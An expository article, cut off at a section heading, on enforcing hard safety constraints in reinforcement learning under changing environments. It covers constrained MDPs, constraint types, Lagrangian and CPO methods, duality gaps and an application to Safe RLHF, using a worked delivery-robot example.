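# Enforcing hard safety constraints in reinforcement learning under non-stationarity

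## What does it mean for a safety constraint to be hard and for the problem to be non-stationary?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm, and requires the agent to keep the cost under a limit while it pursues the reward. Its usual applications are robotics, driving, medical treatment and other areas where a mistake can hurt someone or break something.

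Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* that methods for enforcing safety constraints generally assume a fixed environment. But floors ice over and machines wear out, so behaviour that stayed within a safety limit last month may exceed it today. Two families of methods are relevant to this problem. Lagrangian methods penalise harm and adjust the size of the penalty during training. Meta-learning trains an agent, or the rule that updates it, over many situations so that it adapts faster to the next one. Whether either can enforce a limit without exceptions depends a good deal on what "limit" and "change" mean, and the literature uses both words loosely.

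### The constrained Markov decision process

The formal model starts from the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. The agent then receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent chooses actions according to a policy π, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

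A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c(s, a) and a cost limit d. Write J_R(π) for the average return of a policy and J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] for its average cost per episode. The task is then to

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

With several kinds of harm there are several cost functions, each with its own limit.

For example, a delivery robot makes one decision per trip, and each trip is one episode. It drives fast with probability p and slowly otherwise. A fast trip earns a reward of 4 and a slow trip earns 1. A fast trip causes an average of 0.2 bumps on a dry floor and 0.5 on ice, while a slow trip causes none. The limit is an average of 0.05 bumps per trip. The average reward is 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, so the robot should raise p until the average number of bumps reaches the limit. On a dry floor, 0.2p = 0.05 gives p = 0.25 and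 an average reward of 1.75. On ice, 0.5p = 0.05 gives p = 0.1 and an average reward of 1.3.

The best policy here is stochastic. Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, point out that this is usually true of CMDPs, and that the best deterministic policy can fall short of the optimal one by as much as the whole gap between the best and worst policies. If the robot had to use the same speed on every trip, it would have to drive slowly and earn 1 per trip instead of 1.75.

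### Averages and certainties

The constraint in a CMDP concerns an average, and an average can hide quite a lot. Take a policy that causes one accident of cost 1 in every 20 episodes and no harm in the other 19. Its average cost is 0.05, so it meets an average limit of 0.05 exactly. (It is also hard to catch: a policy with this accident rate gets through 20 episodes with no accident at all about 36% of the time.)

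Stricter constraints limit more than the average cost. A chance constraint caps the probability of harm. Tail-risk constraints mostly use the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over a fixed share of the worst episodes, say the worst 10%. The value-at-risk is the cost at which that tail begins. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) places chance and tail-risk constraints between the expected-cost constraint and the constraint that holds at every time step. The same accident-prone policy fares as follows.

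| Kind of constraint | Example | Policy with one accident in 20 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average cost per episode at most 0.05 | Passes, exactly at the limit |
| Chance constraint | An accident in at most 1% of episodes | Fails: 5% |
| Tail risk (CVaR) | Average cost over the worst 10% of episodes at most 0.05 | Fails: 0.5 |
| Per-episode limit with certainty | Total cost at most 0.05, with probability 1 | Fails in one episode out of 20 |
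| Every-step limit | Cost at most 0.05 at each step, with probability 1 | Fails at the step where the accident happens |

The ranking in the table is only approximate. A CVaR limit implies an average limit of the same size, because the worst tenth of episodes cannot have a lower average cost than all episodes. Chance constraints are harder to rank because they ignore how severe accidents are. With a ceiling of 5% instead of 1%, the policy above would pass, but so would one whose accidents cost 100 each, even though its average cost is 5.

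With a suitable cost function, a limit on expected cost also limits the probability of a violation. Suppose each step the agent spends in an unsafe state costs 1. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping that expected number at or below δ guarantees a chance constraint at level δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this idea. In an episode with T + 1 states, each unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), each safe state costs −δ/(T + 1), and the limit is zero. The costs over the episode add up to the number of unsafe states minus δ. Without discounting, a policy that meets the limit therefore satisfies the chance constraint at level δ. With a discount factor γ below 1, the probability can exceed δ by an amount of the order of δT(1 − γ), unless the designer tightens the constant.

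A policy that satisfies the average constraint also satisfies the chance constraint, but the reverse isn't always true. Suppose a policy gets stuck in an unsafe state for ten steps in one episode out of a hundred. Its probability of harm is 0.01 and its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, so at δ = 0.05 it satisfies the chance constraint but violates the average constraint. Any δ above zero still allows a small probability of harm.

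"Almost sure" constraints must hold with probability 1. *Saute RL* (2022) uses a per-episode limit of this kind and calls it much stronger than the average and CVaR versions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations and notes that almost-sure constraints usually bring more safety and less reward. For the robot, a ban on bumps means p = 0 in any weather, which reduces the reward per trip by 0.75 on a dry floor and by 0.3 on ice.

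Is an every-step limit stricter than a per-episode one? With the same number in both, no. Costs are never negative, so a total under 0.05 forces every single step under 0.05, whereas a hundred steps at 0.05 each add up to 5. The every-step form belongs at the top because it can express more. Wachi and colleagues prove that one can rewrite a per-episode limit as an every-step limit whose threshold varies with the budget left. The threshold η starts at d and follows

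ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − cₜ)/γ,

and the episode's discounted total stays within d exactly when cₜ ≤ ηₜ at every step. Without discounting this is plain bookkeeping: a robot with an allowance of three scratches per shift and two scratches behind it faces a limit of one on its next move. An every-step limit is also something that software can check before the agent acts, and a safety filter does just that, replacing an action that would break the limit.

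### What "hard" means, and when

The word "hard" has at least two meanings in this literature. In *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) take theirs from optimisation theory, where a hard constraint requires the solution to keep a function within a threshold, and a soft constraint only subtracts a penalty when the solution breaks it. They describe one of their baselines, a Lagrangian agent called RC-D4PG, as "hard constraint satisfaction". But this agent only has to keep the expected cost under the threshold, so the policy with one accident in 20 episodes would satisfy the constraint.

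Other authors give the opposite label to much the same technique. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) describes Lagrangian relaxation as turning a hard constraint into a soft one, because a violation acts as a penalty. Coursey and colleagues call a constraint soft if it holds in expectation and hard if the agent never violates it.

Much of the confusion about hard constraints comes from failing to separate whether a solution must meet the threshold from what quantity the threshold applies to. RC-D4PG is designed to meet its threshold in full, but the threshold applies to an average. The quantity matters more to a person standing in the robot's path, because the average can meet the threshold even when some steps are unsafe. In the strict sense, a hard constraint must hold at every step, both during and after learning.

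Wachi and colleagues' catalogue of algorithms marks whether each safety guarantee covers training or only the final policy. Nobody has proved that the common Lagrangian baselines (TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian, RCPO) keep the limit in either case, though they may sometimes do so. Several Lagrangian methods with convergence proofs guarantee safety only for the final policy. Most algorithms whose guarantees also cover training are designed for limits that apply at every step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses constraints that must hold almost surely even during training, and gives planetary exploration and healthcare as examples of where they are needed.

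Suppose the robot learns over 10,000 trips on a dry floor. For the first 1,000 trips it always drives fast and causes about 200 bumps. After that it drives fast with probability p = 0.25 and causes about 450 more. The final policy is exactly at the limit, but training as a whole produced about 650 bumps, and the limit allows 500. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) measures safety over the whole of training with the cost rate, the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps.

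Even a measure that covers the whole of learning can hide violations. Ding and Lavaei add up the violations over all episodes and let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. If the robot runs 100 trips on ice with its dry-floor policy, it exceeds the limit by 0.075 bumps per trip, or 7.5 in total. After 150 slow trips, each 0.05 under the limit, the running total is back at zero, whereas a total that counted only the excesses would still be 7.5. Ding and Lavaei argue that only the long-run balance matters in supply chains and energy systems, and that an agent that does not know the changing constraint in advance may be unable to meet it in every episode. The second argument is a fair point about what an agent can learn, but later safe trips do not undo the collisions on the ice.

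### An environment that drifts

In a fixed environment, training can end and the final policy can take over, but in a changing one the agent has to keep learning, so a guarantee that holds "after convergence" may never apply. Coursey and colleagues formalize this setting as a non-stationary CMDP, in which the transition probabilities, rewards, costs and limits may all differ from one task to the next. For the robot, ice raises the bumps per fast trip. A new house rule that cut the limit d to 0.02 would lower the best p on a dry floor to 0.1, even though the floor had not changed.

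If the floor freezes and the robot does not notice, it keeps driving fast on a quarter of its trips and causes 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 bumps per trip, which is 2.5 times the limit. If it keeps its ice policy after the floor thaws, it causes 0.02 bumps per trip, well inside the limit, but gives up 0.45 of reward per trip. Tomashevskiy makes the general point that a fixed constraint can become either unsafe or too conservative as conditions change.

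It also matters whether a change is abrupt, gradual or recurring. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt through their recent history while their parameters stay fixed. It classifies changes by what changes, how the change unfolds and how well the agent can observe it. The robot's experience on dry floors misleads it in December but is useful again in March, so an agent that discards old data after every change loses data it will need later.

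Most formal work restricts when conditions can change. Tomashevskiy lets them change only between episodes, so the model doesn't cover a floor that freezes halfway through a trip. Coursey and colleagues study abrupt changes and tell the agent when each one happens, so it doesn't have to detect them. Ding and Lavaei allow arbitrary changes from episode to episode but assume a known variation budget, an upper bound on the sum of the distances between successive episodes' parameters. One freeze that raises the bump rate from 0.2 to 0.5 uses 0.3 of the budget, and so do ten steps of 0.03.

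*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a change passive if it happens whatever the agent does, and active if the agent's behaviour influences it. Ice forming on the floor is a passive change. If the robot's fast trips polish the floor until it is slippery, the change is active, and driving slowly helps keep the floor safe for later trips, a benefit that today's bump count doesn't include. Most experiments use passive change, according to the review. The review also shows that non-stationarity depends partly on what the agent can see. If time is added to the state as a hidden variable, a changing process becomes a fixed one that the agent only partly observes. For example, a robot with a good ice sensor has a stationary problem with two kinds of floor.

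### Change that comes from the learner

The agent's own learning is a second source of non-stationarity, even when the environment doesn't change. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) list three ways this happens in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A new policy visits different states, so the training data shift. The true value of each state (the return the agent can expect from there on) also shifts, because it depends on the policy. And the agent learns its value estimates partly from its other estimates, so its targets change even when the policy is fixed. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) also treats shifting data and targets as inherent to deep reinforcement learning and as a contributor to its instability.

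Such shifts may do lasting harm even after the policy settles. Igl and colleagues tested this on image classification, where they could control the change. They disturbed the training data for the first 1,000 passes, for instance by starting with wrong labels and gradually correcting them, and then trained on clean data for another 1,500. Accuracy on the training images hardly suffered, but accuracy on new images ended significantly lower, despite the training on clean data. This evidence is about classifiers, so it applies to agents only by analogy. Their results on game-like tasks are consistent with it, though, since agents generalised better when the researchers periodically transferred the policy into a fresh network.

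Lagrangian training adds another source of non-stationarity. The agent maximises r − λc, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current penalty per unit of cost. When λ rises from 5 to 10, the penalised reward for a fast trip on a dry floor drops from 3 to 2, although the trip itself hasn't changed. An estimate of future value learned under the old λ is then out of date. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) uses separate estimators for reward and cost because λ may change rapidly, whereas earlier work had fed the combined signal to a single estimator. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also separates them, to avoid sudden changes of scale. This protects the estimates from changes in λ, but the policy must still adapt to an objective that changes whenever λ does.

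Drift in the environment and drift in the learner can produce the same average cost. A robot that averages 0.125 bumps per trip may be driving fast with probability p = 0.25 on ice, or with p = 0.625 on a dry floor. The number of bumps per fast trip would distinguish the two cases, since it is 0.5 on ice and 0.2 on the dry floor. A multiplier update that uses only the average cost per trip receives the same signal in both.

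## How does the Lagrangian method turn a safety limit into a price, and which limits can it express?

A Lagrangian method searches for a price λ per unit of cost at which an agent that maximises reward minus λ times cost ends up at the limit. It does not stop the agent from exceeding the limit. Such a price usually exists, but it does not always identify the right policy, and it may not exist for a total ban on harm.

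### From a limit to a price

For a policy π and a price λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

The Lagrangian L subtracts λ from the return for each unit of average cost above d and adds λ for each unit below it. The term λd is the same for every policy, so for a fixed λ, maximising L means maximising the return from the penalised reward r − λc, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can attempt.

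The dual function D(λ) is the largest value of L that any policy can reach at the price λ. A policy that keeps the limit has J_C − d ≤ 0, so its L is at least as large as its J_R. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best reward achievable within the limit, and the dual problem is to find the price that gives the lowest bound. Any difference between that lowest bound and the best achievable reward is the duality gap.

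For the delivery robot on a dry floor,

L = 1 + 3p − λ(0.2p − 0.05) = 1 + 0.05λ + (3 − 0.2λ)p.

Below λ = 15, the factor in front of p is positive, so the best response is to drive fast on every trip, and D(λ) = 4 − 0.15λ. Above 15, the best response is to drive slowly on every trip, and D(λ) = 1 + 0.05λ. The two lines meet at λ = 15, which gives the lowest bound, D = 1.75. This equals the reward of the best policy within the limit (p = 0.25), so there is no gap. The value 15 is also the reward gained per extra bump allowed, since raising the limit by 0.01 bumps per trip would let p rise by 0.05 and add 0.15 to the reward.

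Nobody knows this number in advance for a real task, and it is hard to guess. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty of 1, the robot spent far too much time outside the zone, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with about two dozen fixed penalties on each of four navigation tasks. The best penalty differed from task to task, return dropped above it, and the results gave no rule of thumb for choosing it.

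### The two updates

Lagrangian methods avoid the guess by alternating between two steps. The agent improves its policy at the current price, and then the price changes according to

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I (J_C − d)).

The price rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. It cannot drop below zero, because a negative price would reward the agent for doing harm. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* identifies this rule with integral control in engineering, since the price λ adds up past violations. K_I sets how strongly the price responds to them.

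The rule is also gradient descent on the dual function D. The slope of D at a given price is −(J_C − d), measured for the policy that responds best to that price. For the robot, the slope is −0.15 to the left of 15, where it always drives fast and exceeds the limit by 0.15, and +0.05 to the right. D is convex in every CMDP because it is the maximum of straight lines in λ, so finding the best price is easy if you can compute the best response. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) points out that computing the best response is the hard part, because it is a full reinforcement learning problem. Solving that problem again for each new price would take far too long, so practical algorithms take a few policy steps per price change. Their convergence proofs assume that the policy changes on a faster timescale than the price.

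PPO-Lagrangian is a common example. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Spoor and colleagues start λ at 0.001 and set the limit at a cost of 25 per episode. With these settings, one iteration goes as follows.

1. The agent runs its current policy for 20,000 steps and records the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. For each recorded action, the algorithm estimates the reward advantage A_R, which is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. It estimates the cost advantage A_C in the same way.
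3. It combines them at the current price into a single score, A_R − λA_C. At λ = 0.001 the cost hardly counts.
4. PPO goes over the data up to 40 times in batches of 64. It makes actions with high scores more likely and actions with low scores less likely, and clipping removes any benefit from changing an action's probability by more than 20%.
5. The price update compares the average cost per episode with the limit. If the average was 60, λ rises by 0.035 × (60 − 25) = 1.225, to about 1.23. If it was 15, λ falls to zero.

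In the first iterations, the agent therefore trains almost as if there were no limit. In the learning curves of Spoor and colleagues, agents that adjusted the price λ automatically went for reward first and corrected towards the limit afterwards, while agents with the best fixed λ improved more gradually. Automatic adjustment matched the best fixed λ on two tasks and beat it on the other two. But depending on the task, agents with an automatic λ still violated the limit in 21% to 47% of the time steps after first reaching it, partly because λ oscillates. They conclude that Lagrangian methods approach a limit in the long run but are not inherently safe.

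### Why the gap is zero

It isn't obvious that a price can stand in for a limit in general. Duality gaps vanish in convex problems, where blending two solutions gives a solution with blended reward and blended cost. Policies that make more than one decision don't blend this way when their action probabilities are averaged. Suppose the robot must go through two doors in a row to reach a loading bay. Policy A always goes through both doors, and policy B never goes through either. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that goes through each door half the time, so it reaches the bay on a quarter of its trips instead of half.

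Visit frequencies, on the other hand, do blend. The visit frequency ρ(s, a), or occupation measure, is the discounted share of time in which a policy is in state s and takes action a:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Return and cost are both linear in ρ. The return, for example, is the sum of ρ(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. Any blend of two policies' visit frequencies belongs to some third policy, which takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) / Σ_b ρ(s, b). In the example with two doors, the policy for an equal blend of A and B goes through the first door half the time. It always goes through the second door when it reaches it, because only A's trips get that far. It therefore reaches the bay on half its trips.

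A CMDP written in terms of ρ is therefore a linear program, and a linear program with a solution has no duality gap. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gives a standard treatment of this formulation. Paternain and colleagues extended the zero-gap result to continuous states and actions. They use the blending argument to show that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limits. The gap is then zero if at least one policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit, a requirement known as Slater's condition.

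The argument relies on a single, fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range, and the duality gap is above zero unless the range shrinks to a single value. So if a designer prepares for icy floors by requiring a policy to keep the limit on the worst floor in a range, the Lagrangian method may not find the best such policy.

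### What neural networks and partial optimisation do to the result

The zero gap holds for the set of all policies, whereas a neural network can represent only some of them. Let ε be the largest error, summed over actions in any one state, that the network makes when it imitates a policy as well as it can. Paternain and colleagues prove that the optimal dual value then falls short of the true optimum by at most

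(B_R + λ_ε B_C) ε / (1 − γ),

where B_R and B_C are the largest reward and cost in a single step and λ_ε is the best price for a slightly tighter limit. They conclude that the loss is almost nothing if the network is flexible enough. That depends on the numbers, though. With B_R = B_C = 1, λ_ε = 15, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 16, while the largest possible return is 100. The paper also concedes that the networks in common use mostly output the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they can't imitate arbitrary policies.

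If training is imperfect but the policy step always comes within δ of the best value of L, the final error grows by δ plus a term proportional to K_I. In the paper's test, an agent on a grid had to reach a goal across one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When the researchers computed the best response exactly with a shortest-path algorithm, the gap effectively vanished. When they used a single gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and was expected to settle only near zero. Very coarse policies, which had to behave the same way across large blocks of the grid, could not learn the task.

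The assumption that every policy step comes within a fixed δ of the best is strong for deep reinforcement learning, where nobody can check it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* adds that because each iteration only partly optimises the policy, λ can drift away from its best value even if it starts there.

### Imposing the limit on each update

Early policies can break the limit freely under a Lagrangian method, since the price needs time to rise. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, instead applies the limit to each policy update. From the current policy π_k it looks for the policy π that

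maximises E[A_R(s, a)], subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

The averages use states that π_k visited and actions that π would take there, so the left side of the cost constraint predicts the new policy's cost from the old policy's data. The prediction is reliable only when the two policies are similar, so CPO limits their average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to a small δ.

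Because the prediction can be wrong, the new policy may still exceed the limit. The worst-case excess is √(2δ) γ m / (1 − γ)², where m is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and m = 0.1, this is about 140, which is too large to be useful if the limit is 25. The proof allows much larger violations than the experiments found, so the case for using CPO in practice has to rest on the experiments.

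CPO uses multipliers, but it computes them from scratch at each update. It replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations, solves for the step, and then shortens the step until the estimated constraint holds. If no step of the allowed size would meet the limit, it takes one that only reduces cost. For an extra safety margin, the researchers included in the cost a learned model's prediction of how likely the agent was to enter an unsafe state soon.

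"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared its method, CPO, with a Lagrangian method on simulated robots that ran in circles or gathered apples among bombs. CPO approximately kept the limit in all environments throughout training. The Lagrangian method usually reached the limit eventually but often overshot or undershot it during training. In one failure, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and the cost jumped before λ could respond. Starting λ at 1,000 in two of the simpler environments prevented violations but could greatly reduce reward.

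In a later comparison on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better. The paper on PID Lagrangian methods, which cites this comparison, also notes that CPO's search for a step length takes time. CPO's limit applies to policies during training as well as the final one, but it is still a limit on the average cost.

### Why no fixed price singles out the best policy

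A zero gap means that the right price gives the right reward value, but not that an agent trained at that price will find the right policy. At λ = 14.9, the robot's best response is p = 1, which causes 0.2 bumps per trip, four times the limit. At λ = 15.1, it is p = 0, which leaves the whole allowance unused. At exactly 15, every p gives the same value of L, so maximizing L doesn't single out the right policy, p = 0.25.

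*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same thing with several limits at once. Its agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must move to one of the sites, and at a site it can stay or go back. The best policy picks between the two available actions with equal probability and spends a third of its time in each place. When the limits are replaced by prices, the agent earns 1 per step at the base, λ₁ at the first site and λ₂ at the second. If both prices are below 1, it spends half its time at the base. If λ₁ is above 1 and above λ₂, it stays at the first site forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same.

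The general reason is that an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic policy among its best ones, while a CMDP often needs a stochastic policy, as Ding and Lavaei stressed. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the best constrained policies are always among the best responses to the optimal price. If there is only one best response, it must therefore be the best constrained policy, and the agent finds it. If only a stochastic policy solves the CMDP, at least one deterministic policy is also a best response to the optimal price. Both earn the same penalised reward, so maximising that reward does not single out the stochastic policy.

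The jump may be less visible with neural networks. On each of their four tasks, Spoor and colleagues found a fixed price at which the cost curve crossed the limit. But those curves are smoothed averages over ten training runs, so they could look gradual even if some runs ended well above the limit and others well below.

### Mixing policies and moving the price during use

One remedy is to choose randomly among the best responses. If, before each trip, the robot picks "always fast" with probability 0.25 and "always slow" otherwise, it recovers the best policy. In longer tasks, the agent should choose once per episode and keep to that choice, which averages the policies' visit frequencies. More generally, the average of all the policies from a long Lagrangian run is close to optimal. But it is hard to store, because averaging the weights of neural networks doesn't average their behaviour,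 and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider keeping every network impractical.

Their remedy adds the multiplier λ to the state. During training, the agent sees many values of λ and learns a policy π(s, λ) that responds well to each, without updating λ. During deployment, the algorithm continually updates λ, and the policy responds to its current value.

Suppose the robot makes its trips in blocks of 100, updates λ after each block with K_I = 10, and drives fast when the two speeds tie. At λ = 15 it drives fast for one block and exceeds the limit by 0.15 bumps per trip, so λ rises to 16.5. It then drives slowly for three blocks, staying 0.05 bumps per trip under the limit, and λ falls to 16, 15.5 and 15. The amount by which λ exceeds 15 tracks the excess bumps the robot has yet to offset. The robot drives fast in one block out of four, which is the right average, although no single block uses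 the right policy.

This works because λ changes by K_I times the excess in each update. The total excess over any number of updates is therefore at most the rise in λ divided by K_I, so the average excess goes to zero as long as λ stays bounded. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages satisfy every limit with probability 1 and that the average reward comes within K_I B²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds how far the cost in one step can be from the limit. They assume that some policy satisfies the limits with room to spare and that the cost estimates are unbiased. In a test that required monitoring four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

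The "with probability 1" guarantee applies to an average over unlimited time. A robot that starts from λ = 0 needs ten blocks, or 1,000 trips, to reach λ = 15. It drives fast on all of those trips and causes about 150 more bumps than the limit allows. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because 150 extra bumps don't change the average over unlimited time.

An ordinary Lagrangian method alternates in the same way, but more slowly, because the agent has to relearn its behaviour whenever the price λ crosses a critical value. In the example with two sites, the price passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. The policy with λ in its state switched immediately. Stopping either process and deploying the current policy isn't safe, because that policy may be the one that drives fast on every trip.

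### One price per state, and limits on more than an average

A single price also does not control where the harm occurs. Suppose half the robot's trips are on a dry floor and half on ice, and a sensor tells it which floor it is on. A fast trip earns 15 extra per bump on the dry floor but only 6 per bump on ice. Under a single limit of 0.05 on the overall average, the best policy therefore uses the whole allowance on the dry floor, driving fast on half the dry trips and never on ice. The robot earns 1.75 per trip on average, but people on the dry floor are exposed to 0.1 bumps per trip, twice the limit.

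One multiplier per state can prevent this. The constraint becomes V_C(s) ≤ d for every starting state s, where V_C(s) is the expected cost from that state on, and each state has its own update:

λ(s) ← max(0, λ(s) + K_I (V_C(s) − d)).

The robot's price is then 15 on the dry floor, where p = 0.25, and 6 on ice, where p = 0.1. The average reward falls to 1.525. With many states, a second neural network can output λ(s), but its errors become errors in the constraint. If no policy can keep the limit from some state, λ(s) grows forever there, which at least flags the state as a problem. Each state still has a tie, since at a price of 15 every p on the dry floor is equally good. V_C(s) is still an average over episodes that start in s.

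Adding information to the state lets the Lagrangian method express still more limits. The method can enforce a limit on any expected sum of per-step costs. If the state includes a flag for whether a violation has already occurred, the designer can assign a cost of 1 to the first violation and 0 to later ones. Without discounting, the expected cost is then the probability of a violation, so a chance constraint becomes an ordinary CMDP constraint. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalises the reward when the cost constraint is violated. This method covers expected-cost, chance and CVaR constraints.

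Choosing the size of such a penalty again means setting a price on exceeding the limit. *Saute RL* sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent has used up its budget, so that the limit holds almost surely. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) keeps the penalty finite. Each step's penalty is the change in a fixed function of the accumulated cost, so the penalties along a run add up to the difference between the function's last and first values. This makes it possible to prove bounds on both constraint violation and regret, the reward lost during learning compared with a benchmark policy. But with a finite penalty, the agent may still exceed the limit when the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

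### A limit of zero

When costs are non-negative, a limit d on expected cost bans harm completely only if d is zero. The constraint is then J_C ≤ 0, which a policy can meet only if its probability of causing harm is zero at every step. The theory behind the Lagrange multiplier doesn't apply at this limit, because it relies on Slater's condition. That condition requires a policy with an expected cost strictly below d, and no policy can have a cost below zero.

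The condition normally keeps the price within bounds. Take any policy with reward R₀ and cost d − φ, so that φ is its room to spare. At the best price λ*, the dual function equals the best achievable reward P*, and it is at least as large as the value of L for this policy, R₀ + λ*φ. Hence

λ* ≤ (P* − R₀) / φ.

For the robot, the slow policy has R₀ = 1 and φ = 0.05, so λ* ≤ 0.75/0.05 = 15, which is exactly the right price. At d = 0, φ is zero, so the formula no longer gives a finite bound. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) relies on a bound of the same type, 2/φ. Its method aims at a slightly tighter limit so that learning errors don't push the average cost over the real one. Despite the title, this doesn't cover a ban on cost, because a limit of zero can't be tightened. Paternain and colleagues' bound for neural networks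 fails for a similar reason, since it uses the best price for a tightened limit, which is infinite if no policy can meet that limit.

When d = 0, the update becomes λ ← λ + K_I J_C. Since J_C is never negative, λ can never fall. This does no harm at first in the robot's case. With K_I = 10, λ rises by 2 per update and reaches 16 after eight updates, and the robot drives slowly from then on. But if even slow driving caused one bump per 1,000 trips, λ would keep growing by 0.01 per update indefinitely, and the reward would count for less and less in training. A single false reading from a bump sensor would also raise λ permanently.

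In some problems no finite price is enough to enforce the limit. Suppose the robot can choose any speed v between 0 and 1, which earns an extra reward of v and causes v² bumps per trip on average. At price λ it maximises v − λv², and once λ is above 0.5 the best speed is 1/(2λ). This speed is always above zero, so the robot still causes an average of 1/(4λ²) bumps per trip. Starting from λ = 0 with K_I = 10, the update needs about 16,500 rounds to bring this down to one bump in 10,000 trips. The total number of bumps keeps growing forever, roughly with the cube root of the number of rounds. There is no duality gap, since D(λ) approaches the right value as λ grows, but no finite price makes the robot stop.

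### An application to language models

Lagrangian methods are also used to train language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to write responses that people prefer, using a reward model that predicts their preferences. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Dai, Pan and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model should score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero.

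Dai and colleagues originally wanted a hard constraint that every response to every prompt have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning could not readily guarantee this, so they limited the expected cost instead and alternated between updating the model and updating λ. They applied the procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and human evaluators found the result both more helpful and less harmful. However, the limit on expected cost is much weaker than the original constraint. Harmless responses have negative costs, which can cancel the costs of harmful ones, so nine responses at −1 offset one at +9. Negative costs also let the expected cost fall below the limit of zero, which is useful because λ can then decrease again.

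RLHF usually also includes a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. This affects which limits a price can express, because it makes the best response to each price unique. If the robot had such a penalty, with β = 0.5 and an original policy that drove fast on half its trips, its best response would be p = 0.25 at a price of about 17.7, and nearby prices would give nearby values of p. The penalty removes the tie but slightly changes the objective.

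*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Dai and colleagues' formulation the standard objective for constrained RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and aims to provide a high-confidence guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, so the trade-off can be adjusted without retraining.

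## Why do Lagrangian methods oscillate, and what damps the oscillation?

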